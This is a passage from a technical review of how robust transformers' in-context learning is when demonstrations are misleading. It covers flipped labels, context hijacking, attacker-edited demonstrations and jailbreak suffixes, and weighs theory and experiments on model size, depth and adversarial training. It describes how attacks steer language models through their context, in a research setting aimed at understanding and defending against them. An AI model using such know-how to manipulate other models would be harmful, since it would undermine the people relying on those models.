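The rule for extra demonstrations does not follow from the bound either. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ term does not contain $N$, so adding demonstrations cannot reduce it. Keeping $\rho^2/\sqrt N$ constant would require $N$ to grow as $\rho^4$.

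The paper comes with a version of its main results in the proof checker Lean. This version takes several mathematical results as axioms. A Lean check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions in the code, but not that a linear transformer satisfies those assumptions.

### Flipped labels in 21 language models

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. In the main task, each model labeled texts as SAFE or UNSAFE after four or eight demonstrations, some with flipped labels. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three runs.

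The table shows their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated share that a proportional learner, which matches its answers to the mix of labels, would tolerate if it had the same accuracy with correct labels.

| Model | Head dimension | Accuracy, 8 correct labels | Tolerated share, 4 demonstrations | Tolerated share, 8 demonstrations | Proportional learner |
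|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 1.5B | 128 | 97% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 3B | 128 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 7B | 128 | 98% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The tolerated share rises as models grow from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but head dimension explains little of this. Head dimension doubles between the two smallest models, which should have multiplied the share by 1.41, but the share grew by a factor of only 1.08 with four demonstrations and 1.16 with eight. The three larger models tolerate different shares even though they have the same head dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3B model's lead over the 7B model to its greater number of layers.

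The measure also favours models with higher initial accuracy. The 0.5B model starts 14 points above the 70% threshold, and the 3B model starts 30 points above it. Even if both models responded to wrong labels in the same way, this difference alone could raise the tolerated share from 0.21 to 0.30, as the last column shows. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better accuracy accounts for part of the gain.

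They also conclude that a model must be able to learn in context before it can be robust, because models below 70% accuracy with correct labels tolerated almost no label flipping. Their definition nearly guarantees this result, since a model that starts below the threshold cannot stay above it.

Several of the tolerated shares are above one half. At those levels, a model that relied only on the labels in the prompt would favour the reversed rule. If the 3B model still answered 70% of the queries correctly with 59% of the labels flipped, it must have relied partly on what it already knew about the words "safe" and "unsafe". In the control task, film-review sentiment, the 0.5B model tolerated a share of 0.60, which Zhang and colleagues call an artefact of prior knowledge. Yet they count the 3B model's share on the safety task as robustness.

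The 7B model's drop from 0.57 to 0.47 also fits this reading, because a longer prompt with mostly wrong labels is more likely to override prior knowledge.

The paper gives the tested range as 0 to 0.5 but does not explain how values above 0.5 arose. The researchers may have tested larger shares or extrapolated. With eight demonstrations, the possible shares are multiples of 0.125, and no average of three such numbers rounds to 0.44, 0.51 or 0.59. These figures must therefore come from interpolation or from nominal shares that do not correspond to a whole number of labels.

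For the three smallest Qwen models with four demonstrations, the paper also reports a power law between the number of parameters and the tolerated share, with an exponent of 0.276 and an $R^2$ of 0.999. The values in the table above instead give an exponent of about 0.25 and an $R^2$ of about 0.77.

Results from other model families do not support a steady gain with size. Among the Cerebras-GPT models, the tolerated share fell from 0.30 at 590 million parameters to 0.20 at 1.3 billion, although both have a head dimension of 128. Among the Pythia models, it fell from 0.31 at 1.4 billion to 0.22 at 6.9 billion, but the larger model was only 71% accurate with correct labels, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall.

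### How much of the conflict remains

The two theories measure size the same way, since the rank $r$ and the head dimension $m$ are both the length of the key vectors, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Shi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Rank (regression) or number of heads (parity) | Head dimension |
| Corruption | Random noise in the labels and chance patterns in the inputs | A change in the distribution of hidden rules |
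| Robustness | Low average error on a given task | Low average error under the worst change |
| Directions that matter | Only the strongest, in the case that favours small models | All of them equally |

The last difference is enough to reverse the effect of size, because a larger head helps when the extra input directions it uses carry enough signal but hurts when they carry only noise. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, every direction carries signal, and larger models then do better under Shi and colleagues' formula too. For 20 equally important inputs and 40 clean demonstrations, the unexplained share of the labels' variance falls from 87% at rank 4 to 61% at rank 12 and 34% at rank 20.

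In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the adversary changes the hidden rule and the demonstrations follow the new rule correctly, so the corruption does not include wrong demonstrations. Flipping every label turns $w$ into $-w$. If the rules are symmetric around zero, this leaves their distribution unchanged, so it counts as a shift of size zero. Flipping a quarter of the labels generally produces a prompt that fits no single rule, and the theory does not cover such prompts.

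Since neither theory describes label flipping correctly, the remaining disagreement is between the experiments, and it arises partly from how the researchers measured robustness. Suppose a large model follows the majority of labels and is 98% accurate when they are all correct. It tolerates almost 50% flipped labels, then drops to 2% accuracy. Suppose a small model's accuracy instead falls in a straight line from 84% with no labels flipped to 50% with all of them flipped. It stays above 70% only until 41% of the labels are flipped. The large model tolerates a larger share of flipped labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, but also loses more accuracy in total, as in Shi and colleagues' results.

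The experiments still seem to conflict when fewer than half the labels are wrong. Shi and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost more accuracy than smaller ones as the share of flipped labels grew, while larger Qwen2.5 models tolerated a larger share, up to 3 billion parameters. The experiments used different tasks and different numbers of demonstrations, 16 in one and four or eight in the other. Both used ordinary words as labels, so the models' prior knowledge affected the results.

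### Size and other misleading demonstrations

Recent evidence from one model family supports the claim that larger models are easier to mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested demonstrations that imply a false rule. Larger Qwen3 base models were better at ordinary in-context learning but worse at resisting the misleading demonstrations. Recent commercial models were also misled, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was highly susceptible. Gao and Gao similarly found that larger Qwen3 base models follow flipped labels more strongly.

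The trend is less regular after instruction tuning. Gemma 3 4B was the least affected Gemma model in Krishna Kumar's test on short film reviews, and it also lost less accuracy than the 1B and 12B versions on three of the other four two-label tasks.

When the demonstrations are unusual but correct, larger models usually do better. Qiu and colleagues edited all 32 film reviews in a prompt, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% in Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models lost almost no accuracy. Adding distracting facts to every demonstration of medium-difficulty logic problems lowered accuracy by 6.6% of its original value in Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.4% in Llama 3.1 70B.

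These results do not fit the idea that larger models are generally more distractible. In a control test, Qiu and colleagues replaced some of the reviews with irrelevant factual sentences, which barely affected the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. When only the first four of the 32 demonstrations were unedited, the larger model gave more of its attention to those four than the smaller one did, whereas Shi and colleagues had found that the larger Llama 2 model spread its attention to irrelevant text.

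The direction of the trend probably depends on whether the demonstrations support the right answer. When they follow a false rule, a model does better by ignoring them, and smaller models do this more. Edited but correct reviews still follow the usual rule, so interpreting them well should not change a model's answers.

Larger models also tend to be less sensitive to where the demonstrations appear. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) found that moving the demonstrations within the prompt generally changed fewer of the larger models' predictions. The effect varied by task and did not shrink steadily with size.

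## Depth: whether more layers resist a misleading context

The best evidence that extra layers help a model resist a misleading context comes from context hijacking. In the Nadal example, Li and colleagues counted how many times the prompt had to repeat the true sentence about basketball before GPT-2's answer changed from "tennis" to "basketball". The answer changed after two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version.

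### True statements that mislead

Li and colleagues repeated the test with 300 to 700 items for each of four kinds of fact: people's native languages, citizenships and best sports, and the cities where landmarks stand. Each misleading sentence truthfully said that a wrong answer was wrong. On average, the sentence had to be repeated more times before deeper versions of GPT-2, up to 48 layers, gave that wrong answer. The averages leave out items where the answer hadn't changed by the time the prompt reached its maximum length. If deeper versions had more of these items, the averages understate their advantage.

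These models differ in more than depth. The width (the length of the residual stream vectors) grows from 768 in the 12-layer version to 1,280 in the 36-layer version, and the number of parameters grows from about 124 million to 774 million. The larger model may have a stronger association between Nadal and tennis, or it may process the word "not" better.

A more recent study, *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect of size. The researchers put a short context before a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's score for a wrong answer named in that context. A rise of 1 multiplies a word's odds by about 2.7 against any word whose score stays the same. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models.

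| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| True and related: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| False: the capital of Germany is Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A random word: "Calculator" | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The true and related statements are the closest to the Nadal example. They also raised the correct answer's score, by 1.35 in the smallest model and 3.34 in the largest, so the advantage the context gave the wrong answer shrank from 5.7 to less than 0.6. Larger models therefore resisted meaningful statements better but were more likely to copy random words. The Pythia models showed the same trends.

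This comparison does not isolate depth either, because the models also differ in width. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) report in *Cerebras-GPT* that the smallest model has 10 layers and a width of 768, and the largest has 40 layers and a width of 5,120.

### Layers as gradient steps

To explain the effect of depth, Li and colleagues model context hijacking as a classification problem for linear transformers. Each prompt has a hidden vector $w^*$, and an input $x$ has the label +1 if $w^*\cdot x$ is positive and −1 if negative. The hidden vectors differ between prompts but cluster around a common direction $\beta^*$. A model can learn this direction in training and then classify most queries correctly without demonstrations, so $\beta^*$ represents prior knowledge.

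A misleading demonstration is the point on the boundary between the two classes nearest to the query, paired with the opposite of the query's label. For example, if $w^*=(1,0)$, the query $(0.1,2)$ has the label +1, and the misleading demonstration is $(0,2)$ with the label −1. That label is correct for points just across the boundary, such as $(-0.001,2)$. The test prompt's demonstrations consist of $N$ copies of this one.

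Li and colleagues prove that a linear transformer with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent from any starting point $u_0$. In the version they analyse, every step has the same size $\alpha$:

$$u_{l+1}=u_l-\alpha\sum_i (u_l\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Error on clean training prompts is lowest when the starting point lies in the direction $\beta^*$ and the step size is roughly $1/(nL)$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt. The best step size shrinks as $n$ grows because the sum has more terms, and as $L$ grows because the update is spread over more steps.

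When all the demonstrations are copies of one misleading example, each step closes the same share of the gap between the model's output for that example and its label. This share is $\alpha N$ times the squared length of the input, which is about $d$ for an input of $d$ numbers. After $L$ steps, the share of the gap that remains is about

$$(1-\alpha Nd)^L\approx\left(1-\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^L .$$

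In the example, suppose the model starts from $u_0=(0.8,0)$. It outputs 0 for the misleading demonstration and 0.08 for the query. Each step lowers both outputs by the same amount, so the query gets the wrong answer once the model has closed more than 8% of the gap. A query at $(0.8,2)$, further from the boundary, would start at 0.64 and stay correct until the model had closed 64% of the gap.

### The size of the predicted gain

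This calculation leads to Li and colleagues' bound on the share of queries that the model gets wrong:

$$\text{error}\le c_1-c_2\left(1-\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)\right)^{L}.$$

The positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on how the hidden vectors vary and how far queries lie from the boundary. The symbol $\tilde\Theta$ means "proportional to, apart from constant and logarithmic factors". When the power term is larger, more prior knowledge survives and the bound is lower.

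The first row of the table below uses a hidden factor of one in $\tilde\Theta$ and $Nd/n=0.5$. The second row uses a different assumption, explained below.

| Power term | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor of one | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.597 | 0.607 |
| Same total movement on clean prompts | 0.550 | 0.433 | 0.372 | 0.343 | 0.316 |

In the first row, adding a second layer provides more than half of the maximum gain from depth, and four layers provide about 80%. Training on longer prompts helps much more. Doubling $n$ raises the one-layer value from 0.5 to 0.75, which is above the limit for infinitely many layers.

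The formula cannot account for the size of the effect in GPT-2. With a hidden factor of one, a 36-layer model would tolerate only about 2% more misleading demonstrations than a 12-layer model before the power term fell to 0.5. But the 36-layer GPT-2 needed more than five times as many repetitions in the Nadal example. Most of that difference must come from something the formula leaves out, such as width, training or the way GPT-2 processes negation.

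Even the small predicted gain depends on the hidden factor in the step size staying the same as layers are added. On a long clean prompt, each step closes about $n\alpha$ of the distance between the model's current rule and the least-squares rule. Suppose training leads the model to close 90% of that distance in total, whatever its depth. A one-layer model then needs $n\alpha=0.9$, while an eight-layer model needs $n\alpha=0.25$ at each layer. Both step sizes fit the theorem's loose proportionality to $1/(nL)$, but the hidden factor is 0.9 for one layer and 2.0 for eight. Deeper models then lose more of their prior knowledge, as the second row of the table shows. The theorem is compatible with either row, so it does not prove that depth helps.

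The assumption of equal step sizes is also questionable. Li and colleagues justify it by proving that the order of the steps does not matter, but that proof does not show that equal steps are the best choice. On a gap of size 1, steps that close 10% and 30% of the remaining gap leave 0.63 in either order, while two steps of 20% leave 0.64.

The result is also only an upper bound, so lowering it does not guarantee fewer errors. The result requires training prompts with many more than $d^2$ demonstrations, and $n$ must be large compared with $Nd$. A separate result covers prompts with very few misleading demonstrations, where the error stays close to what prior knowledge alone would give.

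### Trained transformers of different depths

The stronger evidence that depth helps comes from training experiments. Li and colleagues trained linear transformers of several depths on inputs of 20 numbers, with 10 to 40 demonstrations per training prompt. For inputs of this size, the theorem applies only with far more than 400 demonstrations, so these experiments test its prediction outside the range it covers.

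Accuracy fell as the researchers added misleading demonstrations, but deeper models stayed more accurate. Models trained on longer prompts lost accuracy more slowly. Moving queries further from the boundary also made the models more robust, as expected from the two-dimensional example.

The deeper models were also better at using correct demonstrations. On clean prompts, they improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew, and they reached higher accuracy. Their resistance to misleading demonstrations therefore did not come from ignoring all demonstrations.

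With many misleading demonstrations, accuracy approached 50%, and the models' answers became unrelated to the correct label. A model that always gave the misleading label would score 0%, because that label is always wrong for the query. GPT-2, by contrast, gave the wrong answer that the context mentioned.

Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers on this task, with a width of 256 and eight heads at every depth. Deeper models were again more robust. This is better evidence that depth helps than the comparison of pretrained GPT-2 models, because width and training data did not vary. However, every extra layer adds parameters, so the advantage could come from those rather than from more sequential steps.

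### Free edits and flipped labels

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent gain in robustness from extra layers when the attacker could rewrite demonstrations freely. They had tested for a gain because other research had reported that larger neural networks are naturally more robust. Architecture is unlikely to explain why their results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, since both groups based their GPT-2-style models on the set-up of Garg and colleagues. The two studies differed much more in their tasks and attacks.

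In context hijacking, prior knowledge gives the right answer and every demonstration supports a wrong one, so a model resists by staying close to its starting point. In Anwar and colleagues' regression task, the hidden vectors have no preferred direction, so prior knowledge doesn't help. A model has to rely on the clean demonstrations and discount the altered ones, and it can't distinguish between them just by taking smaller steps.

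The attacks also differ in how much they can adapt to the model. In Li and colleagues' test, a misleading demonstration depends only on the query and the hidden vector, so models of every depth receive the same prompts. Anwar and colleagues searched for new edits against each model and did not limit the size of the edits. If extra layers made one edit less effective, the search could find another or make the edit larger.

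Flipped labels fall between these two cases, because the errors are ordinary in size and usually appear alongside correct demonstrations. *Learning to grok* (2024) compared small transformers with two and four layers on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). One corrupted label in a long prompt did not affect the four-layer model, which still resisted strongly when about 40% of the labels were wrong. The two-layer model was easily overwhelmed. If it was also less accurate on clean prompts, part of its weakness may have come from learning the task less well.

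Results for pretrained models are less consistent. In Zhang and colleagues' label-flipping test, tolerance fell from 0.30 in the smaller of two Cerebras-GPT models to 0.20 in the larger, which is also deeper. The larger model has 24 layers. Zhang and colleagues list the smaller one as having 12, but Dey and colleagues, who built it, report 18. The larger model is also wider (2,048 against 1,536) and was trained on more than twice as much text.

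With correct labels, the deeper model was 88% accurate and the shallower one 92%. For a proportional learner, that difference would account for about a quarter of the gap in tolerance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra layers bring diminishing returns in very deep models, but they also credit depth for the 3B Qwen2.5 model (36 layers) outperforming the 7B one (28 layers). Diminishing returns would shrink the gain from extra layers but would not make a 24-layer model worse than an 18-layer one.

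### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of depth, researchers could train transformers that differ only in number of layers, with several random initializations for each depth. A second group of wider, shallower models with matching parameter counts would show whether parameter count alone explains any advantage of the deeper models. Comparing models with equal accuracy on clean prompts would control for how well each model learned the task.

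The researchers would need to test every model on the same kinds of corruption: copies of a boundary example, a fixed share of flipped labels, and arbitrary edits up to a fixed size. They would run each test once with hidden vectors that cluster around a common direction and once with vectors that have no preferred direction. If depth protects models by preserving prior knowledge, its advantage should disappear in the second case.

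For the free edits, they could test each model on edits fitted to that model and on edits fitted to a separate shallow one. If deeper models resisted only the edits fitted to the shallow model, their apparent robustness would come from those edits transferring poorly. Anwar and colleagues' transfer results for larger models make this a serious possibility.

The experiment would compare the weights that training finds at each depth. How many layers a transformer needs to represent a robust classifier is a separate question.

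## Whether the weakness lies in the architecture or in the training

Several studies have changed the training but not the architecture, to look for weights that let a model resist an attack and still learn from clean demonstrations.

### Training on altered demonstrations

While training their 8-layer GPT-2-style regression models, Anwar and colleagues used a five-step version of their gradient search to alter one or three demonstrations in each prompt, and the models learned to give the correct answer anyway. They trained some models this way from the start, for 500,000 steps, and gave others 500,000 steps of ordinary training followed by 100,000 steps of adversarial training.

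Both schedules gave similar robustness, so a fifth as many adversarial steps were enough for a model that had already had ordinary training. Models trained against attacks that altered three demonstrations also became much more robust to attacks that altered seven. Seven is still below the ten that an ideal method could tolerate in a prompt with 40 demonstrations.

Models trained on altered labels became somewhat more resistant to altered inputs, and models trained on altered inputs became somewhat more resistant to altered labels. Training on altered inputs helped a lot when the attacker changed both, because 20 of the 21 numbers in such an attack belong to the input.

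Training against label attacks moderately raised the error on clean prompts, while training against input attacks hardly changed it, possibly because altered inputs are easier to recognise. A vector of 20 standard normal numbers nearly always has a Euclidean length between 3 and 6, so a model can recognise a much longer input without comparing it with others. Correct labels vary more between demonstrations, and a model may have to compare several to find a wrong one. A model that recognises oversized inputs one at a time could also discard seven of them as easily as three.

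The same kind of search had succeeded against the ordinary models, so retraining removed at least the weaknesses that were easiest to find. A better search might still find edits that work on the retrained models.

### Strong and weak features in a one-layer model

Exact proofs exist for a different attack, in which the attacker changes the query but not the demonstrations. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses a one-layer linear transformer that classifies inputs as +1 or −1. In each training task, one input feature equals the label and all the others correlate weakly with the label. The strong feature differs between tasks, so the model has to identify it from the demonstrations. The attacker can shift every feature of the query by up to a fixed amount.

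The researchers found the best weights for each kind of training, with every weight limited to between 0 and 1. After ordinary training, the model adds up the query's features with equal weight. After adversarial training on moderate shifts, it gives feature $i$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_{n,i}\Big(y_n+\sum_j x_{n,j}\Big),$$

where $x_{n,i}$ is the value of that feature in demonstration $n$. Features that were large and agreed with the labels in the demonstrations therefore count for more.

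Suppose the correct label is +1, the strong feature is 1, each weak feature is 0.05, and the attacker can lower every feature by 0.1. With $n$ weak features, the ordinary model's score is proportional to $0.9-0.05n$, so it answers incorrectly when $n$ is more than 18. The adversarially trained model gives each weak feature a twentieth of the strong feature's weight. Its score is proportional to $0.9-0.0025n$, so it answers correctly with up to about 360 weak features.

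The same weights also helped on images. The next table shows average accuracy at distinguishing two classes of images, with and without an attack on the query.

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94 | 4 | 93 | 72 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91 | 20 | 89 | 62 |
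| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 68 | 21 | 64 | 34 |

The ordinary model is a weak basis for comparison, however. Its demonstrations affect the size of the output but never its sign, so it gives a query the same answer whatever the demonstrations are. It can do this because Kumano and colleagues assume that every informative feature is positively correlated with the label. In this set-up, adversarial training made the model use its demonstrations in choosing an answer.

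The study also found an architectural limit. If the attacker is strong enough, the best one-layer weights are all zero, so the model always outputs zero. With 1,000 features and weak features of up to 0.1, this happens when the attacker can shift each feature by about 0.27. A simple rule that takes the sign of the largest feature would withstand shifts of up to 0.5, but one layer of linear attention cannot implement it. The proof measures success by the average of the output multiplied by the correct label, not by accuracy.

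### Robust weights in a two-layer model

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves results about the error rates of models with several layers. The inputs in the two classes come from Gaussian distributions with opposite means. Each task rotates this pattern in a new random direction, and the model must infer the rotation from clean demonstrations. The attacker can then move the query by a limited distance.

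A case with two features illustrates the result. In class +1, the first feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. In class −1 the means are −1 and −0.1. The first feature gives a large but noisy signal, and the second gives a small but steady one. A classifier with weights $h=(h_1,h_2)$ predicts the sign of $h\cdot x$. If the attacker can move the query by a distance $\delta$, its error rate is

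$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\cdot h-\delta\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2h_1^2+\sigma_2^2h_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ contains the means for class +1, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. The term $\delta\lVert h\rVert$ is the most that the attacker can take off the score.

Without an attack, the best weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 and 10. With an attack, the best weight is

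$$\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number that grows with $\delta$. For $\delta=0.13$, $\tau$ is about 0.1 and the two weights are equal.

| Ratio of weights | Error on clean queries | Error when the attacker moves the query by 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10, best for clean queries | 8% | 31% |
| 1:1, best under attack | 14% | 18% |
| 10:1, proportional to the means | 16% | 19% |

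The best attack moves the query along the direction of the weights. Against the 1:10 weights, it shifts the second feature by 0.129, which is more than that feature's mean, so on average the feature points to the wrong class. Against equal weights, it shifts each feature by 0.092, and the first feature, whose mean is 1, loses little of its signal.

One layer can produce only the third row of the table, at least in the symmetric form that Kumano uses for the experiments. It averages the inputs multiplied by their labels, which gives the means $(1, 0.1)$. A second layer can also use the means multiplied by the variances, $(1, 0.001)$. Combining the two gives either of the other rows:

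$$1.01\,(1,\,0.1)-(1,\,0.001)=(0.01,\,0.10),$$

$$1.11\,(1,\,0.1)-(1,\,0.001)=(0.11,\,0.11).$$

The first line has the ratio 1:10 and the second 1:1. The same two-layer architecture can therefore implement either the fragile solution or the robust one, which differ in a single coefficient. If the two features had equal variances, both solutions would be proportional to the means. One layer would then be enough, and ordinary training would give the best possible robustness.

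Kumano proves that a linear transformer can approach the lowest possible error under attack if it has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the informative directions. That many layers are not always necessary. In the example, a one-layer model comes within about a percentage point of the lowest possible error under attack. It is also more robust than a two-layer model with ordinary training, because it cannot represent the 1:10 weights. The second layer mainly improves accuracy on clean queries, from 84% to 92% with ordinary training.

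### What each kind of training finds

Kumano's next theorems concern the weights that training selects. If adversarial training finds the weights with the lowest loss, the model's error under attack exceeds the best possible error by an amount that shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N,$$

where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of demonstrations per task. The result covers tasks that the model did not see in training. With ordinary training, a fixed gap remains whenever there are at least two distinct variances, however many tasks and demonstrations are available. In the example, more data would only help an ordinary model approach the 1:10 weights more closely.

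Real training might not find the weights with the lowest loss. A separate proof shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the best robust error for two layers and at most two distinct variances, provided that only the last layer's key-query matrix changes during training.

Simulations with 100 features and ten distinct variances agreed with the theory. A ten-layer model with adversarial training essentially reached the best possible robust error, and a two-layer one came close. A ten-layer model with ordinary training remained far from the best possible error.

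### The cost in clean accuracy

The robust weights in the two-feature example raise the error on clean queries from 8% to 14% because they make less use of the second feature, which is easy to attack but very informative when there is no attack. Kumano proves that this trade-off between accuracy and robustness can persist even with unlimited data.

The table shows accuracy for ten-layer linear transformers trained on 1,000 simulated tasks.

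| Demonstrations | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 | 63.5 | 84.8 | 67.8 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 45.1 | 93.6 | 76.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 45.1 | 94.0 | 77.6 |

More demonstrations made the ordinary models more accurate on clean queries but less robust. A likely reason is that a model needs many demonstrations to locate the low-variance directions, which are also the easiest to attack. The ordinary models' robust accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 16 points in these rows.

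Robust prediction can also need longer prompts. Kumano proves that, in one setting, a single demonstration brings the error of ordinary prediction within a fixed distance of the best possible, while robust prediction needs demonstrations in proportion to the square root of the number of features. Going from 100 features to 10,000 would therefore require ten times as many demonstrations.

Six-layer transformers with softmax attention showed the same trade-off on images from classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. The adversarially trained models started from the weights of the ordinary ones, so they had more training in total. The extra training alone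 is unlikely to explain such large gains, since ordinary training does not reward robustness.

When the attacker changes demonstrations instead of the query, robustness does not always reduce accuracy on clean prompts. In regression without label noise, for example, least trimmed squares is robust and loses no accuracy. The moderate loss that Anwar and colleagues found for label attacks may therefore reflect the limits of their models or training.

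This difference also affects why ordinary training fails to find robust weights. In Kumano's tasks, the fragile weights have a lower ordinary loss because they are more accurate on clean queries. In noiseless regression, a fragile method and a robust one can be equally accurate, so the ordinary loss does not distinguish between them.

### Robustness from a weaker response to demonstrations

Adversarial training can also make a model respond less to all its demonstrations, including the correct ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer linear transformer on regression. The attacker adds $M$ demonstrations to a prompt that already has $N$, and can move each added input by up to $\varepsilon$ without changing its label.

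The trained model still averages the labels as in the earlier formula for linear attention, but with a different matrix $A$. For standard normal inputs of $d$ numbers, $A$ multiplies by

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{d+1}{N+M}+\dfrac{\varepsilon^2dM^2}{(N+M)^2}}.$$

With $d=20$, $N=40$ and $M=10$, the multiplier is 0.70 when $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the attacker can move each added input by 4.5, about the length of a typical input, the multiplier falls to 0.057. The model then resists the attack because it learns almost nothing from the prompt, and its average prediction on a clean prompt is about 6% of the correct value.

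Fu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error under attack. The bound keeps the same order of magnitude if the number of altered demonstrations in training grows as the square root of the number in the attack. If the attack altered four times as many demonstrations, training would then need to alter only twice as many. But the bound is always at least $2d$ for these inputs, while a model that always answers zero has an error of $d/2$ by the same measure. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt.

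Experiments on language models are more encouraging. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests that ended in a string of tokens chosen to make the model comply. Training with strings of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks by at least 30%, even when the attack strings had up to 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for strings of 50 tokens.

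Protection against other attacks was uneven. For one attack that rewrites the whole request, training with 20-token strings lowered that attack's success rate on Vicuna 7B from 84% to 42%, and training with longer strings did not lower it further. The training also made the models' answers worse in general, though they were still roughly as good as an older reference model's answers, or better.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a training method that alters the vectors representing the tokens, which takes less computation than searching for harmful text. They proved a bound for linear transformers that improves as the alterations in training become larger. It also depends on how evenly the model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, stretches different directions. Adding a penalty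 for uneven stretching gave six language models a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones well.

These experiments confirm that further training can make a pretrained transformer more robust. But the models learned to refuse requests, and did not have to infer a task from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations.

### Training language models on corrupted context

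Other researchers have trained models on damaged text without searching for the most harmful changes. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used a 10-layer attention-only transformer that continues number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupt. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 90% of the numbers were corrupt, and its accuracy on clean sequences stayed above 99%. Heavier corruption in training was counterproductive. Training with 90% of the numbers corrupted reduced accuracy on clean sequences to 60%.

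Garg and Beck then trained Llama 3 8B on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words. This generally made the model more robust, most clearly when it had to find an answer in a passage. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, and the best amount of corruption to use in training varied by task.

*DSL-LLaDA* (2026) compares two ways of training diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. When half of the visible context was random, models trained with noisy context predicted 23 to 30% of the hidden tokens correctly, compared with about 12% for models trained only to fill in hidden tokens. More training of the second kind did not help, so the extra robustness came from exposure to noisy context rather than from additional computation.

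The choice of clean demonstrations in training also matters. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four pretrained models on tasks such as translation, varying how they selected the demonstrations accompanying each training example. With random demonstrations, the models gradually stopped benefiting from relevant ones. When the demonstrations were always the most similar ones, the models became more likely to copy an answer that belonged to a different input. A mixture of similar and unrelated demonstrations avoided both problems. Malu and colleagues measured copying with deliberately mismatched inputs and answers, so their result is directly relevant to wrong demonstrations, although they did not test an attacker.

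*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies a setting closer to adversarial demonstrations. Its model is a transformer that chooses actions after reading a record of earlier actions and their rewards. This record plays the same role as demonstrations. During training, simulated attackers learned to falsify the rewards while the model learned to find the best action anyway. The trained model significantly outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards, but it is a specialised decision model rather than a general language model.

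Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical about the role of training. They attribute the robustness trend in their label-flipping tests to model capacity, and conclude that instruction tuning mainly helps small models become accurate enough to be tested. But instruction tuning does not normally teach a model to discount wrong demonstrations, so its small effect is weak evidence of how well training designed for that purpose would work.

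### Limits of retraining

The proofs about altered queries in linear transformers do not extend to altered demonstrations. The earlier argument about extreme labels in one-layer linear attention holds for any number of layers without normalisation, so neither more of these layers nor better training can remove the weakness to extreme labels.

Even Kumano's robust two-layer weights, which can be nearly optimal against changes to the query, are defenceless against a change to one demonstration. When one demonstration has a very large input, the second layer contributes a term that grows as the cube of that input's magnitude. An attacker can then reverse the answer by choosing the input's direction, while leaving its label at +1 or −1.

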